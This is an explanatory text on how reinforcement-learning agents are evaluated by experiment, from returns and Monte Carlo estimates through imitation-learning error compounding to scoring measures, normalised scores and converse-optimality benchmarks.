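# Evaluating reinforcement-learning systems by experiment

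## Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the program receives a numerical score for what followed, but it isn't shown what the right decision was. A learning algorithm uses these scores to adjust the program so that its total score increases over time. The methods were first developed on problems small enough to fit in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces their spread to video games, drones, communication networks and language models that reason.

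For a small task with known rules, we can calculate exactly how well a trained program performs. For most other tasks, the usual method is to let the program act many times and average the results, as *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains. We need a few terms to say what this average measures.

### The loop, in a small maze

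The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of that action, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Then the agent chooses again.

A robot's motors and joints count as part of the environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot decide how they respond. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, even when it runs on the same computer as the agent.

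For example, an agent might start at the foot of a T-shaped maze. One move takes it to the junction, and a second takes it into the left or right arm. The exit is past the end of the left arm, and a trapdoor is past the end of the right arm. Each move within the maze brings a reward of −1, which penalizes taking longer. Leaving through the exit brings +10, and falling through the trapdoor brings 0.

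The state of an environment is everything about its present condition that bears on what happens next. In this maze the state is simply the square where the agent stands. The observation can hold less than that. Suppose the agent has a camera that shows only the walls of its own square. The two arms then look identical, although in one of them the agent should walk on and in the other it should turn back. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the similar case of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building. Memory helps here: an agent that keeps a record of its last turn can tell the two arms apart. (The literature uses the name Markov decision process for a problem in which the observation gives the whole state, and adds "partially observable" for one in which it does not.)

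A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. It can be a table with one row per square, or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and it can involve chance. Suppose the policy in the maze is to keep walking and, at the junction, to turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2.

### Return and expected return

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. In the maze, an episode ends at the exit or the trapdoor. Some tasks, such as keeping a chemical vat at the right temperature, have no natural end. For these, Murphy uses the average reward per step instead of the sum of rewards. A rollout is the record of what the agent observed, did and received as rewards in one episode under a given policy.

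The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that goes to the junction, turns left and walks out collects −1, −1 and +10. With γ = 0.9 its return is

G = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

Without discounting (γ = 1) it would be 8. An agent that turns right collects −1, −1 and 0, for a return of −1.9.

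Murphy gives two purposes for the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on forever, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours agents that reach the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Many learning algorithms discount future rewards internally because it makes learning easier, even when the task itself has no discount. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats that discount as a setting of the algorithm and recommends scoring such an agent by its undiscounted return.

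Because chance plays a part, in the policy or in the environment or in both, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The quantity of interest is therefore the expected return, which the literature writes J(π), with π standing for the policy. It is the average over all the episodes that could happen, each weighted by its probability. For the maze it takes one line:

J(π) = 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × (−1.9) = 4.58.

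The value 4.58 describes the policy, and no single episode returns it. It also depends on the environment and the starting state. If the trapdoor were moved to the left arm, the same policy would have a much lower J.

### Training runs, seeds and simulators

The policy in the maze was given, but in practice a learning algorithm has to produce it. The algorithm typically starts with a roughly random policy, lets the agent gather experience, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. One complete execution of this process is called a training run, and it produces one agent.

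Patterson and colleagues give an example of a run in which an agent learned a simple maze. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.99. In its first episode the agent happened to reach the goal in under 200 steps, for a return just below 0.2. The next episode took so long that its return was practically zero. By the end of the run the agent was reliably reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps, which is close to the best possible. Whether the early failures should count against the agent depends on what one wants to know. Whiteson and Littman (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, say that they typically do, since the agent has to perform while it is learning.

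Chance affects a run through the starting values of the neural network, the actions the agent tries out, and often the environment itself. A computer makes these "random" choices using a sequence determined entirely by one starting number, the random seed. Running the same program with the same seed should in principle produce the same agent, but changing only the seed produces a different one, which may be noticeably better or worse.

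Most of this work uses simulators, programs that serve as the environment and that papers often simply call "the environment". *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used standard for connecting simulators to learning algorithms, in which each turn of the loop is one function call. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests how well models that take in both pictures and text can play old video games, uses this interface. The function takes a number for the chosen action and returns a picture, a reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and some extra information. One flag means that the task itself has ended, and the other means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode short.

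Researchers use simulators mainly because learning takes so much experience. For example, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports five training runs on each of ten games in its main experiments, with 200 million video frames per run. Playing those ten billion frames at the original console's 60 frames a second would take a little over five years without a break. Simulators run far faster. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a set of Atari games to run on graphics processors, and trained agents for 100 million steps on a single processor in under an hour.

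Nothing breaks when an agent fails in a simulator, and the experimenter also has more control. Patterson and colleagues note that much of the field uses deterministic simulations, in which the same actions always have the same results, and that this gives researchers far more control than most natural sciences allow. An experimenter can return the agent to exactly the same starting state a thousand times. The experimenter can also pause the simulation. The games in *AtariBench* stop while the model works out its next move, whereas traffic on a real road keeps moving.

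Four settings come up again and again in the literature.

| Setting | Observation | Action | Typical reward | One episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari video games | the colour picture on the screen | a joystick position, with or without the fire button | points scored in the game | one game |
| Simulated robot control | joint angles and speeds | forces at the joints | distance walked | until the robot falls or time runs out |
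| Real robots | cameras and joint sensors | motor commands | +1 for an object put in its place | one attempt, after which someone resets the scene |
| Language models on checkable tasks | the problem and the text so far | the next piece of text | 1 if a program accepts the answer, otherwise 0 | one complete answer |

The Atari games come from the Arcade Learning Environment. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it gives the agent 18 possible actions and an image of 210 by 160 pixels, and in 2015 a single learning method surpassed human-level play on 29 of 49 of its games. Simulated robots usually run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits OpenAI Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium, with putting both behind one interface, so researchers could try an algorithm on either without extra work. Training language models on tasks whose answers a program can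 check, such as mathematics problems, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The environment may then be little more than a list of problems and the checking program.

### The basic experiment

Most other machine-learning systems are simpler to test. A classifier, for example, is a program that assigns each photograph a label such as "cat" or "dog". Its makers collect photographs with known labels, set some aside at random before training, and afterwards count the classifier's mistakes on them. If it gets 700 out of 10,000 wrong, its estimated error is 7%. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) explain in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average loss over them (here, the share of mistakes) is an unbiased estimate of the classifier's true error. Any one test set may give a figure that is too high or too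 low, but the differences cancel out over many test sets. Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions influence what it meets next, so a fixed set of examples cannot simply replace the environment.

The basic experiment for an agent is to freeze its policy, let it act for n episodes, and average the returns:

estimate of J(π) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random samples. In the T-shaped maze, 100 episodes would give about 80 returns of 6.2 and about 20 of −1.9, with an average near 4.58. The error depends on how much single returns vary. Their standard deviation here is 3.24, and the average of n independent episodes typically differs from J(π) by about 3.24/√n. That is 0.32 for 100 episodes and 0.03 for 10,000, so each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many episodes.

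Testing an agent by running it in its environment takes little time or money in a toy maze, but can take a great deal elsewhere, for instance when each episode is a trial on real customers or a run of a slow simulator. Liu and colleagues report that researchers still rely heavily on such tests to compare algorithms and choose their settings, even when they train agents entirely on old records, because estimates from those records can carry errors that are hard to remove.

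The formula leaves the experimenter some decisions that can change the result, such as where an episode ends. *AtariBench* originally tied the end of an episode to the loss of lives. Under that rule, adding a short instruction to survive could change both the length of an episode and the reward in games where staying alive brings more chances to score. Two teams that end episodes differently may therefore publish different scores for the same policy on the same game.

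Even when the experimenter has settled all this and the average is precise, it measures only the reward that one trained policy collects in one environment. The experimenter must still decide what it means to compare two agents when each agent's actions shape the situations it faces. The average also doesn't show whether the same algorithm would have produced an equally good agent from another seed, or whether the people who ran the comparison tuned the rival algorithm as carefully. An agent that gets out of a maze may have memorised it and be unable to solve one with the walls moved, and an agent that earns a high reward may not be doing what its makers wanted. If a thousand episodes contain no serious harm, the experimenter still has to estimate how often it will occur. A way of walking that works in MuJoCo may not work on a wet floor. Where it is too dangerous to let an untried policy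 act, the experimenter has to work out how much can be learned about it from records of what another policy did.

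## Why a fixed test set is not enough for an agent that acts

Running an agent in its environment can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so it would be convenient to grade it on a fixed test set, like a classifier, without letting it act. An experimenter could record an expert at work, store each state with the action the expert took in it, and count how often a new agent picks the same action.

A test-set average estimates performance only on the distribution the test set came from, but an agent's policy determines which states it will meet. An agent can therefore match the expert on nearly all the recorded states and still earn far less reward, because it may spend much of its time in states that nobody recorded.

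The lecture slides *Approximate Policy Iteration And Performance Difference Lemma* state that supervised learning works, in theory and in practice, if training and testing match. Experimenters can partly correct for a mismatch by reweighting the records to resemble another policy's experience. Perfect agreement with an expert is the one score that does determine the return, because an agent that takes the expert's action in every state the expert can reach never leaves those states and earns exactly what the expert earns. After a single disagreement, the agent may enter states the expert would never reach, and its return may differ from the expert's.

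The second premise holds much more for some systems than for others. A machine that sorts letters has no effect on which letter comes next, but a car that drifts to the left gets a different view of the road. The effect can be very large even in a simple environment. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) describe a learner that starts out spending 20% of its time in the second state of a two-state environment. As it learns, that share falls as low as one in ten million, although the rules of the environment never change.

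### The state distribution and the performance difference lemma

The state distribution of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state. For an episode of T steps it is

d_π(s) = [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_T = s)] / T,

where P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at the first step, and so on. In the T-shaped maze an agent makes three decisions: at the foot, at the junction and in one of the arms. The policy that turns left with probability 0.8 spends a third of its steps at the foot, a third at the junction, 27% in the left arm and 7% in the right arm. A policy that always turns left spends no time in the right arm, so records of it can't show what another agent would do there. (With discounting, later visits count for less: Kakade and Langford weight the visit at step t by γᵗ and rescale so that the shares add up to 1.)

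The performance difference lemma, which comes from the same paper, connects this distribution to the return. It needs one more quantity. The advantage A_π(s, a) is what an agent gains by taking action a once in state s and following its policy π from then on, compared with following π all along. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the lemma is

J(π′) − J(π) = the sum over all steps t of E[A_π(s_t, a_t)],

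where E stands for the expected value, and the states s_t and actions a_t are those of the new policy π′. With discounting, the right-hand side becomes the average advantage over the new policy's state distribution, divided by 1 − γ. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a two-page derivation.

To see why it holds, let the new policy act for the first k steps of an episode and the old one for the rest. As k goes from 0 to T, the expected return goes from the old policy's to the new policy's. Raising k by one changes a single decision, and the expected return changes by the advantage of that decision in whatever state the new policy has reached. These T changes add up to the difference between the two policies' expected returns.

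This can be checked in the maze. Without discounting, the old policy, which turns left 80% of the time, has an expected return of 6, and the new policy, which always turns left, has a return of 8. From the junction, turning left returns 9 and turning right returns −1, so the old policy's average from there is 7. Turning left therefore has an advantage of 2. The two policies agree everywhere else, and the difference in their returns is also 2.

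The sum uses the old policy's advantages at the states the new policy visits, but a fixed test set holds states the old policy visited. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch" and illustrate how severe it can be with a row of 50 states that has the goal at one end. Two of the three possible actions lead away from the goal, so an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Records of that agent would in practice never include the goal, so nobody could learn from them how much reward a better policy would earn.

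### Two robots on a painted line

Suppose an expert robot follows a painted line to a charging point 100 steps away. It never leaves the line, so every recorded state is on it. Two other robots, A and B, imitate the expert. At each point on the line, each takes the expert's action with probability 0.99 and otherwise steps off. Once off the line, A steps straight back on, while B drives on ahead and never finds the line again. There is no time limit.

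A always arrives, a little late. B arrives only if it gets all 100 steps right, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the expert on recorded states | 99% | 99% |
| Agreement with the expert on the robot's own first 100 states | about 99% | about 63% |
| Trips that reach the charging point | 100% | about 37% |

The two robots behave identically at every point on the line and differ only in states the expert never visits, so recording another million trips by the expert would not distinguish them. To arrive 99% of the time, B would have to match the expert on 99.99% of the recorded states.

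If we replace the floor beside the line with a stairwell, A does just as badly as B, since no policy can recover from the fall. So an error can be permanent because the agent hasn't learned to correct it, or because the environment makes correction impossible.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, give an upper bound on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert. Let e be the imitator's error rate on the states the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and suppose each step has a cost of at most 1. Then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²e. For robot B this bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is also the maximum possible cost of a 100-step trip, so in the worst case a score of 99% guarantees nothing about the robot's performance over the whole trip.

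*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) has a short derivation for an imitator that never recovers from its first error. If the task has T steps and the error rate is e, the first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹, and the imitator loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss that grows with T²e until it approaches T, the maximum possible loss. With an error rate of 0.1%, this imitator loses on average 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. An imitator that loses only the steps on which it errs would lose on average 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

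The worst case does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, then by the paper's formula it can make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items when it has to use its own predictions instead.

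The same paper proves a milder bound, uTe, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. Here u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and e is the error rate on the states that the imitator itself visits. For robot B, u is small because the expert could steer it back to the line after any single error, but e is 37%.

An experimenter can measure that second error rate by letting the imitator act and asking the expert what it would have done in each state the imitator reached. Ross and colleagues based a training method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") on this procedure. It adds the expert's answers to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats. Testing this way is less convenient than using a fixed set because somebody has to run the agent. The labelled states are also specific to the agent that visited them.

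Later work disputes how much of the T² penalty is inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitators trained on the log loss, which is higher the less probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. The number of demonstrations needed for a given return doesn't grow with the length of the task if four conditions hold: the expert never acts at random, the learner uses one rule for all steps, it can represent the expert's policy, and the total reward has a fixed maximum. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as episodes got longer.

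That is good news for people who train imitators, but a test-set score is still not enough to evaluate one. Foster and colleagues confirm that, even in an environment with three states, a given error rate can reduce return by as much as Ross and Bagnell's bound allows. Their own guarantee comes from controlling behaviour over whole trajectories. They also expect that learning from fixed demonstrations is unstable in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

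The condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy often fails, too. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of walking robots that learn from a policy trained in a simulator with information no real robot has. With continuous actions, such as forces at a joint, error can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a small deviation can grow exponentially with time, up to a cap.

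*IPR-1* (2025) reports that agents trained on human demonstrations reproduced difficult manoeuvres faithfully, but often stood idle or kept repeating one action in unfamiliar situations.

### The tandem experiment

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both received the same visual input, but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up an equivalent experiment with Atari games.

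The experimenters trained two agents. Each used a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, and chose the action with the highest estimate. The networks had the same design but different random starting values. The active agent played the game and learned from what happened. The passive agent trained on exactly the same batches of data in the same order, but played only during tests. Training ran for 200 rounds of a million steps each, and after every round the experimenters tested both agents for 500,000 steps.

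Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were enough for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

In a second version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and kept learning from games that the frozen original played. Its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

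In one variant, low error on recorded data went together with complete failure at the task. The experimenters trained the passive network only to predict the returns in the recorded games. Its prediction error on those games fell as intended, but the policy that acted on its predictions collapsed. When they repeated this with a fresh network, the error fell again and play never rose above the level of random moves. Part of the explanation is that the recordings lack certain actions as well as certain states. A competent player seldom makes bad moves, so its records contain little that would correct an overestimate of their value.

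Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Learning from its own estimates.** The passive network used its own predictions as training targets, which can magnify errors. Giving it the active agent's targets removed the overestimation but closed little of the gap in performance, so this amplifies the problem without causing it.
- **Narrow data.** The passive agent did relatively better when the active one took more random actions. A larger store of past data mostly slowed its decline.
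- **Wrong generalisation by the network.** The gap was smaller with wider networks. It disappeared when the passive agent took over all but the last layer of the active agent's network.

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Replacing 10–20% of the training data with the agent's own experience reduced the gap substantially, and an even mixture removed it. Pong was an exception to many of these failures. It has only three actions, and in many states the choice has no irreversible consequences, so mistakes usually do little lasting harm, as when robot A strays onto the floor beside the painted line.

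The same effect has appeared in newer agents. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) again found that the passive agent tends to do worse. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared active and passive agents on 31 tasks, most of them in simulated robotics. They used DreamerV3, a method in which the agent learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The states along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 37 for those along the final path of the agent that replayed the same data in the same order.

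Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a feedback loop. The passive agent enters an unfamiliar state, its model predicts badly there, and the resulting action leads to an even less familiar state. An agent that could collect new data when its model became unreliable matched the active agent's performance with extra interaction equal to 6% of the recorded data. Expert demonstrations alone were not enough, but adding exploration data helped.

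Fixed records can even mislead about the direction of an effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers a learner that chooses twice between two options. It tries the worse option, gets no reward, and shifts towards the better one. When we replay the log, the learner appears to end up better if it gives that result less weight. But if we actually reduce the weight and let the learner continue, it can end up worse, because that result pushed it towards the better option.

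### Distribution shift and performative prediction

Policy-dependent states cause a problem similar to ordinary distribution shift, in which the world changes for reasons unrelated to the system under test. For instance, a hospital buys a new scanner, and a program that reads the scans makes more mistakes. A fresh set of labelled scans from the new machine fixes the test for every program that anyone might want to compare. With policy-dependent states, however, a fresh set of records serves only the policy that produced it, even if the world stays the same. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) separates the two problems mathematically. The performance difference lemma compares two policies in one environment, and another result compares one policy in two environments.

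Performative prediction occurs when using a predictor changes the population it makes predictions about. The change usually builds up between one version of the system and the next. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the pattern without using the term. In its example, a company trains a model to write email subject lines that keep wavering subscribers from leaving. The new style annoys some of the most loyal customers, and the company trains the next model on the behaviour of customers the first one has already affected.

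A simulator helps to tell the cases apart. If only the agent's states depend on its policy, the experimenter can compare policies fairly by resetting the simulator and running each one in it. If the subscribers change in response to the emails, a simulator built from last year's subscribers will be wrong, and running it more times won't correct it. A system can have both problems. A recommender affects what a user sees next during a visit, and over months it may also change what users want.

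### Single questions and tool use

A fixed test set does work for a language model that answers separate questions. If each question starts a fresh conversation, the model's answer to one question has no influence on the next. Each episode then consists of one decision, and the state distribution is the distribution of questions, which is the same for every model. With T = 1, Ross and Bagnell's T²e becomes e. The share of correct answers on a random sample of questions is then an unbiased estimate of the expected return, as it is for a classifier.

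This holds only if the model writes its own answer from beginning to end, because each piece of text it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If a tester instead supplies the partial answers, by showing the model a correct solution and counting how often it predicts the next word, the model is like Kääriäinen's program when that program is still given the correct previous item. A mistake in the second line of the model's own calculation might make everything after it wrong, and the next-word score wouldn't measure that.

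The same distinction applies to tasks where the model can look around before it answers. *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026) treats answering at once as the special case of an agent that stops at step zero. Many different scenes may fit the agent's first view, and each further view rules some of them out. A test set of first views and questions measures how well a model answers without moving, and even the best possible model can only score so high on it. To test a model that moves, the tester needs a scene that can supply the view from wherever the model goes, because two models may walk to different corners of the room.

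A language model that uses tools is a full example of the multi-step case. When a model repairs a program, it edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. The message it reads at step four depends on what it changed at step three. A tester might take a log of a skilled programmer's session and check whether the model would have typed the same command at each point, but this has the same problem as grading robot B on the painted line. The log contains no error messages from mistakes the programmer didn't make, so it can't show whether the model would notice and undo its own mistake.

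Errors can also come from outside the model. *AIPO* (2026) describes a model that consults other models while it reasons, and warns that false information from them can spread through later steps and mislead it. As a safeguard, the paper proposes rewarding only final answers that a program can verify, which should favour reasoning that filters out bad advice. Evaluators again need a model's own rollouts to tell whether it has learned to do this.

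A benchmark for agents can still use a fixed list of starting tasks, which makes comparisons easier. But it also has to supply a working file system, website or set of collaborators that responds to whatever each agent does, and every new agent has to be run in that environment.

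## What is scored: the trained agent, the learning process or the algorithm

An experimenter can use the returns from an experiment to score the trained agent, the learning process or the algorithm. A score for the trained agent measures how well it performs after training. A score for the learning process includes the poor returns from early in training. A score for the algorithm estimates how well it would do if run again with another seed. Papers often report one number for all three, but the choice of what to score can reverse which of two methods looks better.

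### Rats, subspecies and species

Patterson and colleagues compare reinforcement-learning experiments to a laboratory study of how rats learn a maze. An agent corresponds to an individual rat. A fully specified algorithm, with every setting fixed, corresponds to a subspecies such as the common lab rat, whose members have much in common but differ in how well they run the maze. An unspecified algorithm, with some settings still open, corresponds to the whole species *Rattus norvegicus*.

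In an experiment from the same paper, 1,000 agents trained on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and gets a reward of −1 at every step. All the agents used DQN (deep Q-network) with the same settings. Their average final return was about −425, but most agents were near −450 and a smaller group reached about −250. The average is a fair description of the algorithm, but hardly any agent performed close to it.

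A company that wants one good controller can train twenty agents and keep the best, so it needs a score for that agent. A researcher who says that one learning rule beats another is comparing algorithms, and one excellent agent is weak evidence for such a claim. A claim about an algorithm that doesn't specify its settings is broader still, so it needs results across many settings.

### Five ways to summarise a training run

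A learning curve plots return against the amount of experience. Researchers usually reduce it to one number, in one of these ways:

| Measure | How to compute it | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return after learning stops | Freeze the final policy and average its return over test episodes | How good is the agent we ended up with? |
| Best checkpoint | Test the policy at intervals during training and report the highest average | How good was the best agent along the way? |
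| Last k training episodes | Average the returns of the final k episodes, with learning still switched on | How well does the agent perform late in training, while still learning? |
| Area under the learning curve | Average the return over the whole of training | How well did the agent do while it learned? |
| Regret | Add up J* − J(π) over all training episodes, where J* is the best possible expected return and π the policy used in that episode | How much reward did learning cost, compared with acting perfectly from the start? |

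The last three measure online performance, the reward an agent collects while it is still learning and exploring. Return measured after learning stops does not include this reward, so an agent can explore throughout training, earn almost nothing, and still get a top score. That is fine for a robot that learns in a simulator before it starts work, but not for a system that learns on real patients.

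Regret is closely related to the area under the learning curve. If every episode starts from the same state, regret over K episodes equals K times the gap between the optimal expected return, J*, and the average expected return per episode, so regret ranks algorithms the same way that average does. Regret also shows how far an algorithm is from optimal, since zero means it performed optimally in every episode, but computing it requires knowing J*.

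The best checkpoint's score has an upward bias that the other measures lack. Suppose a policy stops improving early, with a true expected return of 100, and the experimenter tests it 200 times during the rest of training. Each test averages a few episodes and has a standard error of 10. The highest of the 200 results will be about 127 on average, although no policy was ever better than 100. More frequent testing raises it further. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends testing the winning checkpoint again on fresh episodes. The second score is unbiased for that policy, but it doesn't show whether the agent kept the policy as training continued.

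Centipede, an Atari shooting game, shows how much this matters. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that they combined with hand-designed descriptions of the screen. These are the average scores over the last 100 training episodes before each milestone:

| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
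| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

Sarsa(λ) is five times as good as DQN when judged by its best milestone. DQN is more than twice as good when judged by the last 100 episodes of the full run, by which point Sarsa(λ)'s play has collapsed. The area under the curve again favours Sarsa(λ) by a wide margin, because it played well for most of the run.

Machado and colleagues recommend the last-k average, at several milestones, because they want agents that keep improving with experience. Someone with a different goal, who only wants a good Centipede player, can save the policy at 100 million frames and ignore the later collapse. Such collapses were uncommon. Sarsa(λ) did significantly worse at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only three of 60 games.

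Sometimes none of the five is the right summary. Patterson and colleagues give the example of landing a helicopter, where the agent's worst landing late in training matters more than its average one. They also suggest measuring learning speed as the number of steps before performance passes a chosen threshold, and stability as how often performance later falls below it. Because a lucky episode can cross the threshold long before the agent has learned anything, they require three results in a row above it, though they admit that no theory supports the choice of three.

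### Steps, episodes and cutoffs

All these measures depend on how much experience the agent gets and on what we count as experience. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two agents in a maze. One explores thoroughly for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while the other reaches the goal by chance after 100. In the second episode, the explorer goes almost straight to the goal. Plotted by episode, the explorer seems to have learned far faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Patterson and colleagues therefore prefer to give agents a fixed number of steps.

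In many Atari games, training for a fixed number of episodes also distorts the comparison. Better players survive longer, so an agent that improves early gets more data than its rivals and can increase its lead. Machado and colleagues instead count video frames, including those that pass while the agent repeats an action, because how often the agent chooses an action is part of the algorithm's design.

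A time limit, or cutoff, can also change the scores. The original Mountain Car had none, and agents with a simple table-like representation took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. OpenAI Gym later introduced a limit of 200 steps. Because the reward is −1 per step, no episode can return less than −200 under this limit. An agent that would have taken 3,000 steps to finish gets the same score as one that would have taken 201, and the typical DQN result of −450 could not occur.

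The limit also changes the learning problem because it returns a stuck agent to the start. When Patterson and colleagues ran a neural-network method called EQRC with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the short limits made it look much better and much more consistent. They still consider a very long limit useful because it stops one unlucky episode from using up a whole run.

### Scores between two reference points

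A Centipede score of 2,839 tells most readers nothing, and nobody can sensibly average it with a Pong score, which never exceeds 21. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. If random play earns 200 points, the human 7,200 and the agent 1,600, the agent's normalised score is 0.2. An agent can score above 1, and the human reference depends on who played and under what conditions. When the human barely beats random play, the denominator is small, so a modest gain in points can raise the normalised score enough to dominate an average over many games.

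The best possible return would be a better upper reference, and Patterson and colleagues suggest rescaling returns between the worst and best possible values when the experimenter knows both. For most tasks nobody knows both, so an experimenter can rank one algorithm above another without knowing that both perform terribly.

Two papers from 2026 avoid this problem with a method called converse optimality, which chooses the answer first and builds the environment to fit it. Researchers normally fix an environment's rules and look for the best policy, but finding it is intractable for most complicated systems. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the costs and the lowest total cost achievable from each state, then solves for rules of motion consistent with both.

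In a one-dimensional example, the state is a position s and the action a is a push. Each step costs 1.5s² + a², and the discount factor is 0.5. We choose 2s² as the lowest possible total cost from position s. Setting the next position to s + a then satisfies the paper's equations, and the best push is −s/2. This push makes the current step cost 1.5s² + 0.25s² and moves the agent to s/2. The total cost from there is 2(s/2)² = 0.5s², which the discount halves to 0.25s². Adding this to the cost of the current step gives the chosen 2s².

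Suppose one flawed agent never pushes and incurs a total penalty of 3s², while another jumps straight to zero and incurs 2.5s². An ordinary benchmark would rank the second agent higher. Here we also know that its penalty is 25% above the minimum, and this difference from the optimum is called the optimality gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove the general result for systems with random disturbances, which in the simplest family only add a constant to the optimal cost. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks where the best action changes abruptly and to tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. For the partially observed tasks, the paper defines the optimum over what the agent could have inferred from its own history, because comparing the agent with an optimum that uses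 hidden information would be unfair. The agent never sees the optimal solution during training. The test tasks include jointed arms, vehicles and quadrotor-like aircraft. An optimality gap on one of these tasks does not directly measure how far an agent is from perfect play on Atari, where the optimum is still unknown.

### Rankings that reverse with more data

Atari researchers traditionally use a budget of 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. A much smaller budget is also used, of 100,000 interactions, or less than two hours if each action lasts four frames. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that researchers wrongly assumed that the best methods at the large budget would also be the strongest baselines at the small one.

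The methods that do best at 200 million frames learn the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, where DQN learns only the average. C51, QR-DQN and IQN are of this kind. Dueling, a simpler design from 2016, separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds. At 100,000 interactions, Korkmaz found the following human-normalised scores across games:

| Method | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
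| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Dueling's median score is more than twice C51's and more than four times IQN's. C51's mean score is slightly higher than dueling's, so the reversal is clearer for a typical game than for the total. Korkmaz also took the settings for all the small-budget runs from DrQ, a method built on dueling, and this choice may have helped dueling.

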